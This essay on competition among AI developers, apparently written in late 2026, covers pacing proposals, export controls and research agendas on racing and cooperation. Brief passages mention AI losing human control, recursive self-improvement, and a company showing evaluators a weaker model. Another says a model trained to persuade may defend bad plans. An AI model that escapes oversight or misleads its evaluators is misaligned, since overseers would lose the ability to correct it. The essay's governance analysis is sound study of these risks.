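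InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the Accord but thought voluntary promises too weak, because a single company that breaks its word can endanger the public. This concern, raised by a signatory, is the reason for a common rule. The audits may still be worth having, because investors and customers can punish a company if an auditor publishes a damaging report, even if a court can't.

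### Waiting before AI improves AI

In November, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed firmer limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to exceed certain levels of ability until they reach specific safety milestones, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Altman backed the idea. Pachocki wanted to measure ability partly by perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

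Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that companies divide text into tokens differently, so a limit on average error per token could treat equally good models differently. Suppose Alder's and Birch's models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,000 units. If Alder's software divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and Birch's into 1,800, the average error per token is 0.77 for Alder and 0.56 for Birch. A rule that stopped training when this average fell below 0.7 would stop Birch and let Alder continue. Measuring the error per character would remove this problem, and Pachocki did propose using other measurements as well. But if the limit used only error per token, Anthropic's models would look closer to it than OpenAI's, so someone other than a competitor should choose the measurement.

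Pachocki also published some of OpenAI's own figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as accepting that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would normally keep such figures secret, unless it expected them to discourage those rivals.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a US law. News reports give their main terms:

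1. Companies must assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally, as well as before releasing them.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test the models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Evaluators with access similar to an employee's must work inside the companies.
4. Companies must wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a more capable new model to improve future models.
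5. If capabilities pass set thresholds and safeguards haven't kept up, the government can block further training or use.

The fourth principle is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own and may lengthen the wait later. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is what the prisoner's dilemma predicts from a company that wants a strict rule for everyone but would be at too great a disadvantage if it followed the rule alone. Reuters likewise attributed the shorter wait to pressure from investors and the AI race.

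Even the 90-day wait might slow research only a little at first, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would speed up research by 10 per cent, a company would lose a little over one day of progress by waiting 14 days, and about eight by waiting 90. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company would lose 7 and 45 days. So the rule would slow a company most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is the situation Amodei fears. This also means Anthropic hasn't necessarily given up much by adopting the 14-day wait.

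The rule has a large exception, which lets Anthropic use the new model for alignment, security and safety work during the wait. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides where safety work ends and capabilities work begins. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a method that makes a model better at following instructions may also make it more useful.

### Six weeks without pretraining

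Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said the extra time had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

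If this account is right, the delay is the strongest evidence in the record against a pure race, because it held back a future model, whereas the summer's pauses dealt with problems that were already public. In Gan's model, however, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

Tech Trenches asks how any outsider would know that the delay happened, since Anthropic chose both the original date and the new one. Six METR researchers might be able to check, because they have had access similar to an employee's since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risks, so even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic moved something.

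Anthropic, meanwhile, kept selling its models and released two new ones, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI continued to release leading models and said they meant to moderate the pace rather than stop. Reuters reports that Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models. We can't yet tell what the pause will cost Anthropic, because customers may keep paying for existing models.

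Amodei hopes that other companies will copy such measures. He calls this a "race to the top", and his main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This would be a case of competition improving safety, although Amodei is judging his own strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. Researchers could test Amodei's claim about recruitment by checking whether companies adopt a practice soon after losing recruits over it.

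### Washington, Beijing and claims about China

In a pure race between states, each government refuses to slow down and cites the other as the reason. Trump's public position fits this fairly well. In September, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day of the Accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. According to InfoCom, he has used the danger of China catching up to argue for milder rules.

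Amodei makes a similar claim about China but concludes that the United States should block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stop people there from using data centres remotely. This would protect the American lead, so companies could then proceed more cautiously. Chhabra (2025), who testified to a Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. The same fear of China therefore supports both milder and stricter rules at home, depending on how large the lead is and what it is for.

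Export controls can also make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. If controls increase the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also increase enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If enmity rises only to 0.6, safety improves to 0.67. Nobody has measured how much controls change the lead or enmity, so we can't use the model to decide whether they are wise, but it does show why they can't be judged by the size of the lead alone.

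Companies that support these controls also gain from them commercially. Anthropic argued in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must stay ahead, and Amodei also wants tougher measures against distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. Such measures would protect Anthropic's products from cheap imitations. But Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic had stopped serving companies with majority owners in China or other restricted countries, wherever the companies were based, which presumably cost it some sales.

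The two governments did agree to talk. On 25 September, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China called the dialogue an AI dialogue. A reporting channel slows neither country, so even states that cared only about winning the race might want one to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. The channel would be better evidence of the two governments' intentions if it led to joint rules and ways of verifying them, as the Institute for Progress recommends.

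The pressure on American companies may grow in January, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for legislation. Some lawmakers want much more than pacing. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams). Trump could veto either kind of law.

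### Do the companies want to slow down?

Karnofsky told Wiblin that the prisoner's dilemma explains almost nothing about the problem of AI risk. In his view, too many developers don't believe in the danger or don't care about it, so they wouldn't slow down even if everyone else did. He said joining the race would be wrong, like littering, if everyone wished to go slower. But if most competitors will race anyway, he argued, a careful company changes little by staying out, a conclusion that suits him given his ties to Anthropic.

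A year later, the heads of several rival companies said they did want a slowdown. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks they see a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will slow down without some assurance that the other will too. Karnofsky may have been right in 2025 but out of date by late 2026, because that summer's incidents could have raised estimates of the danger enough to turn a deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma. His claim is also still partly right if even one strong competitor doesn't want to slow down, and Zuckerberg's reply suggests that not everyone shares Amodei's view.

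Fear of harm explains why the companies stopped some training that customers would never have seen. It doesn't explain why they kept releasing new models, unless they also feared losing to each other. Together, the two fears explain most of the record, including Amodei's request that the law require a longer wait than his own company's.

Legal and security pressure probably contributed. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, citing security concerns it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A company that expects more such orders may prefer to limit itself first and help write the law. Amodei published his five principles four weeks after the Democrats won Congress, which fits this explanation. But he had already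 called for pacing in September, when the White House was resisting regulation.

Scientific American reports that some sceptics also see Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy, and Tech Trenches points out that the second essay came 11 days after the company's shares began trading. The shares rose 5 to 10 per cent that day, depending on the report, though index funds were also due to buy them. The September essay is harder to explain as a bid for publicity. AI stocks fell after it, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. Publicity is a better explanation for when Anthropic announced its pretraining delay than for the delay itself.

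Collusion deserves more attention. Rivals who agree to slow development can spend less on research and profit from their current products for longer, while customers miss out on improvements. Amodei said that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Anthropic's plan to convene rival companies to discuss a slowdown could therefore be both a sensible safety measure and a danger to customers. However, some of Amodei's proposals would be odd for a cartel. He wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even when they comply with the new rules, and he would let individual states adopt stricter rules.

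These motives can coexist, and one company may have several. They do predict different things, which researchers could check as the companies' next decisions become known:

| Reading | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The companies want to slow down, but only together | They support a binding law and slow down once it covers everyone | They lobby to weaken the law when it looks likely to pass |
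| Most companies don't want to slow down | When one pauses, the others speed up and recruit its staff | Rivals match a costly pause that no law requires |
| They fear causing harm | Internal records show pauses after alarming tests that the public never heard about | They pause only after an incident reaches the press |
| They fear regulators and courts | Pauses begin with official orders or lawsuits and end with them | Pauses continue after the legal threat has gone |
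| They want good publicity | Announcements cluster around share sales while training continues at full speed | Evaluators confirm that training stopped and that the delay was costly |
| They are colluding | Prices rise, spending on safety doesn't, and the companies seek rules that keep out newcomers | They accept outside enforcement and make it easier for newcomers to compete |

Anthropic's decision in January 2027 about whether to start pretraining may test the first two readings. Suppose a rival has just released a clearly better model and Anthropic's security work is unfinished. A company in a pure race would start pretraining anyway. If Anthropic waits, the rival's next step will show whether restraint spreads, but only if METR or someone else with access can confirm that both companies are doing what they say.

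## Research programmes for studying AI under competition

We will learn more from Anthropic's decision in January if someone arranges beforehand to record how the company makes it. Researchers have proposed ways to study such decisions since at least 2018, though *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, says the field still lacks clarity about its different research programmes. Most proposals list questions or planning methods, and few specify what data to collect.

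### Advisers who are ready in time

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, set out an early agenda in *AI Governance* (2018). He imagines that within a year a leading lab concludes that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking or persuasion in another 6 to 24 months. He asks what someone would need to know to advise that lab, and sorts the questions into what is technically possible, how companies and governments will compete, and what institutions would be ideal.

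Some of his questions about races are close to testable claims. He finds it plausible that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, but notes an economic model in which the race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. He also conjectures that states will cooperate more readily if they can verify compliance quickly and if a state that cheated would need a long time to gain a decisive advantage. Researchers could estimate both times by measuring how many days inspectors take to notice a banned training run and how large a lead the run would give. This would ease the problem of secrecy, because a government could work out how much undetected cheating it could tolerate.

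Two years later, in an essay with the same main title, *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) argued that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of such research comes from the expertise, contacts and authority that researchers acquire and from the new people they train, rather than from written answers. He predicted that any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, but that writing it would prepare people to write a better one when they needed it.

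Dafoe's example is nuclear control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. The attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on quarrels over Eastern Europe, technical details of bomb-making and the characters of a few negotiators, none of which Wells could have known. Dafoe concludes that experts can help only if they can adapt what they know to the situation and are already trusted by the people in power.

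This addresses the shortage of time better than the shortage of evidence. The 80 per cent is Dafoe's own estimate, and he ran a centre that trained such experts. It is also hard to judge whether a field is ready for a crisis before the crisis arrives. Tetlock's results suggest that well-connected advisers could give bad advice with more authority. Funders could guard against this by scoring the advisers' short-term forecasts. According to his GovAI staff profile, *Allan Dafoe*, he now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, so he has the access he recommended, but at a company with a stake in the race.

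### Experiments on cooperation

Dafoe also helped to start a programme in which researchers can run experiments. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) asked AI researchers to study how people and machines can find ways to make one another better off. They identified four abilities this requires: understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. Alder, for instance, would have to judge whether Birch means to wait, share test results without revealing how to build its model, and make a promise that it can't quietly break. Dafoe and colleagues warn that the same abilities can help a group exclude or coerce outsiders. Even so, Dafoe thinks cooperative AI might be about as important as aligned AI, according to 80,000 Hours.

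Researchers in this programme can repeat their tests, which nobody can do with real companies. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others. The models consistently chose not to cooperate when they played a game only once. *CoopEval* then tested repeating the game with the same partner, showing players their partners' past behaviour, letting players sign contracts, and offering a mediator to choose for them.

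In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are each choosing whether to delay a release (cooperate) or hurry it (defect), and each can sign up to let a mediator choose for them. If both sign up, the mediator delays both releases. If only one does, the mediator hurries that company's release. When Birch has signed up, Alder gets 2 by signing up and at most 1 by staying out. When Birch hasn't, the mediator hurries Alder's release, as Alder would have done anyway. So Alder never does worse by signing up.

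In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation. In the experiment, contracts and mediation worked best among capable models, and cooperation from repetition fell drastically when partners kept changing. But the program running the game enforced every contract and made the mediator honest. Real companies would need someone to do both, and an antitrust authority might object to the arrangement.

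Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers still test AI systems alone, although the systems will soon interact. They call for more simulations and for studies of how well simulations match real deployments. Until someone does those studies, the success of mediators in *CoopEval* is evidence only about language models in small games.

### Planning for particular futures

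Another approach is to describe a possible future and ask what people would need to know in it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, do this for four futures. The two researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and regard loss of human control as the default result if anyone builds superintelligence soon. In the first future, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, which Barnett and Scher call an off switch, and eventually use it. In the others, the US government races to build superintelligence itself, companies continue with little regulation, or countries keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. Barnett and Scher rate the dangers of each:

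| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are their own judgement. The first row describes a halt that countries have already managed to set up, so a government choosing a policy today would also have to consider the risk of trying to set one up and failing.

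Their list of about 400 research questions is useful even to someone who rejects the ratings. One question they mark as especially important is how to reduce racing among American companies while regulation stays light. They want people to study options such as inspections, central allocation of computing power, limits on the number of firms, and sharing profits so that the winner doesn't take everything. They admit that many of the questions are one or two steps away from a well-defined project.

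*Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) describes Karnofsky's "nearcasting" as answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's, which narrows the range of futures to consider. An analyst asks what the main actors could do in that world, which facts make those actions possible, and how the real future will probably differ. If an AI company announced next March that its system could replace its own researchers, the analyst would already know who runs the company, which agency could intervene and what the law lets that agency do.

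Nearcasting makes it easier to study AI systems that don't exist yet, because it assumes they will arrive in a world with today's institutions. That assumption may be wrong. *The first type of transformative AI?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for rapid AI progress, compares several paths. On one, AI speeds up AI research before it changes much else, and AGI arrives in a world much like ours. Forethought thinks that preparing to automate safety research is especially important on this path, and that a coordinated slowdown may be worth preparing for too. On another path, AI transforms the economy first, so it is a much bigger political issue by the time anyone can build AGI, and governments may be struggling to keep up. A nearcast suits the first path, but it could badly mislead a government if AI follows the second.

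*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, an online essay, argues that too few people combine such pieces into a single picture. It guesses that hundreds of people were working on alignment but fewer than 20 on models of the whole situation, and argues that the task is easier if AGI is 5 to 10 years away instead of 20 or more. In the discussion below the essay, the writer revised an estimate of the time between unremarkable AI and AI that controls the world. The first estimate was one or two years, and the second, after further reflection, was a median of 3.5 years with a range from 6 months to 15 years. Such changes show how fragile the picture can be, since a plan that works over 15 years may be useless over 6 months.

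### Better data

Evaluators inside companies, whom Amodei and Altman have promised to admit, could log every release decision as well as check safety practices. Each entry would give the original planned date, the tests managers had asked for, the unresolved faults and anything managers said about competitors. Historians got this kind of evidence about Boeing only after two crashes. The log should also record whether the company released the same model that outsiders tested, because Barnett and Scher worry that a company could give testers a weaker version, put little effort into finding dangerous abilities or leave out bad results. Managers who know about the log may say less in meetings, so evaluators should also record what managers do.

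Researchers could compare US states that adopt the same rule at different times. Suppose one state requires banks to have a person review AI loan decisions, and its neighbour introduces the same rule a year later. If the reviewed share rises from 40 to 70 per cent in the first state and from 45 to 55 per cent in the neighbour during that year, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points (30 − 10). Banks in the first state that are near the border would be especially informative, because they compete with banks the rule doesn't yet bind. If they comply less or lose more customers than banks further inland, that is evidence that a rule works differently when it binds only some competitors. The method works much less well for AI developers, who usually sell the same model in every state, so a rule in one state changes what happens in the others. A state may also pass a rule because of a local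 scandal that would have changed the banks' behaviour anyway.

Researchers can make any of these studies more convincing by publishing their predictions before a policy takes effect. Dafoe's 2018 agenda says a good forecasting target should track the event that matters, be unambiguous, and be reasonably uncertain. A forecast with a 1 per cent chance of coming true yields on average about a twelfth as much information as one with a 50 per cent chance. "Companies will publish more safety reports" is a poor target because companies can publish more reports without doing more testing. "The median company will finish 90 per cent of its planned tests" is better, if evaluators record the plan in advance.

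Finally, researchers can study the same scenario with people, AI agents and a formal model. The AI race experiments came close to this, but they didn't vary what matters most in Fudenberg and Koh's models, how quickly a company learns that its rival has slowed down. A new study could tell some players immediately and others several rounds later. If people race equally hard in both versions, the formal model has probably left out something important about them. If people, AI agents and the companies in the model all race more when the news is late, the case for fast inspections is stronger, though the study still wouldn't show how much inspections would slow a real company.

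### Does a rival's release shorten safety testing?

OpenAI's shorter tests could be a response to rivals' releases or, as the company says, a result of automation. Evaluators inside several companies could collect the data needed to tell which explanation is right.

**Data.** On the day a model enters testing, the evaluators record the planned finishing date and the list of tests. Later they record the actual finishing date, any tests the company dropped and any serious faults it found. Each week they ask staff how likely a rival is to release a comparable model within a month, to distinguish surprise releases from expected ones. A panel that hasn't seen the testing records decides which releases count as comparable.

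To estimate how a rival's release affects the length of testing, researchers should start the comparison on the day of the release. If they simply compared models that met a rival's release during testing with models that didn't, the first group would contain more of the long tests, because a longer test gives rivals more days on which to release something. Rivals' releases would then seem to make testing longer. Suppose Alder plans to test a model for 60 days, Birch unexpectedly releases a model on day 20, and Alder stops testing on day 45. The researchers look for another Alder model with a 60-day plan that reached day 20 without an unexpected release from a rival. If Alder tested that one for 58 days, the first test fell 15 days short of its plan and the second fell 2 days short, so this pair suggests that Birch's release cut testing by 13 days.

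**Confounders.** Both companies may have hurried for the same reason, such as a big conference. Birch may also have released early because it heard that Alder was nearly ready, in which case Alder's haste caused Birch's release. The researchers could repeat the analysis using only releases whose dates Birch had fixed before Alder began testing. Automation shortens tests over time, so the models in each pair should have close dates. Serious faults lengthen tests, so the two models should also have had similar faults on the day of the rival's release.

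**Result that would refute the claim.** Suppose five companies each test six models a year. After two years there are 60 models, and let us say that 30 met a surprise release and 30 serve as comparisons. If the gap between planned and actual testing typically varies by 15 days (its standard deviation), the standard error of the estimated cut is

15 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 3.9 days

The researchers register the claim that a surprise release cuts testing by at least 10 days on average. If they find no difference, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a cut of 7.6 days to an increase of 7.6 days, which refutes the claim. If they find a cut of 5 days, the interval runs from a cut of 12.6 days to an increase of 2.6 days, so they need more data. Models from one company resemble each other, so the real uncertainty would be somewhat larger.

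The list of dropped tests would show whether Alder tested less or only finished sooner. Researchers could also use these records to test Dafoe's idea about small margins, by comparing how Alder responded to surprises that nearly erased its lead and to surprises that left it well ahead. But they would need about four times as many models, or eight years at the same rate, to detect a 10-day difference between those two effects as reliably as they could detect a 10-day cut.

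### AI as a research assistant

AI could speed up much of this work. A model can read thousands of policy documents, extract dates, look for flaws in a plan and play the part of a rival. Barnett and Scher want researchers to prepare projects to hand to AI systems once those systems can do safety research.

Strategy is harder to delegate to AI than coding because nobody can quickly check the answer. A model trained on hundreds of essays that call AI an arms race may recommend racing because the phrase is common. Agreement among a thousand copies of the model would add very little evidence that the advice is right, since they were all trained on the same essays. If people rewarded the model during training for answers they found convincing, it may also be better at defending a bad plan than at recognizing one.

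Historical cases are a limited test of a model's advice because its training data may reveal the facts that decision-makers lacked. A model asked to advise President Eisenhower on the missile gap, for example, has been trained on texts that say how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Forecasting events after the model's training is a fairer test. Researchers could also swap the names of the countries or companies in a problem and check whether the advice changes when it shouldn't. They should use models from more than one developer, since Alder's system may be biased about whether Alder should slow down.

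### Withheld data and dangerous findings

Companies can refuse to take part or to share data, as Anthropic did with the most important data behind METR's report on Anthropic's research speed. If only careful companies admit evaluators, the testing study will probably underestimate how much rivals' releases matter. A law could require every large developer to keep the records, but companies would still decide what to write down.

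Publishing the results could also make the race worse, because managers who read that their rivals cut testing may do the same. Stein-Perlman suggests that it may be harmful to spread the idea that powerful actors have incentives to race, or that the country needs a Manhattan Project for AI. Barnett and Scher's list has this problem. They call an American race to superintelligence reckless, yet one of their most important questions is how an American project to build it could gain a decisive advantage over other countries.

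Researchers could delay publication or show the results to all the companies at once. But outsiders can't correct mistakes in results they haven't seen, and if companies do cut their tests when a rival releases a model, regulators need to know about it.

### Acting before the results are in

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, but that "we don't need to wait for certainty". It recommends a portfolio of work suited to different possible dates. The testing study is a further reason not to wait, since even its simpler question would take two years to answer, and companies may release several generations of models in that time.

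Barnett and Scher make a similar case for building an off switch now. They argue that people who disagree about the danger can still agree to preserve the option of stopping, because building the switch doesn't commit anyone to using it. They accept that an authoritarian government could abuse such powers, but think that careful design and shared control can reduce this risk.

Whether to act early therefore depends partly on how easily people could undo a mistake. A government can drop a reporting rule within months if it proves useless, but a merger of the leading companies would be much harder to reverse. The government could immediately require the records that the testing study needs, and introduce a more burdensome rule in some industries or places before others. Waiting would be especially risky for the records, because researchers may never be able to reconstruct the original testing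 plan if nobody writes it down before a rival's release.
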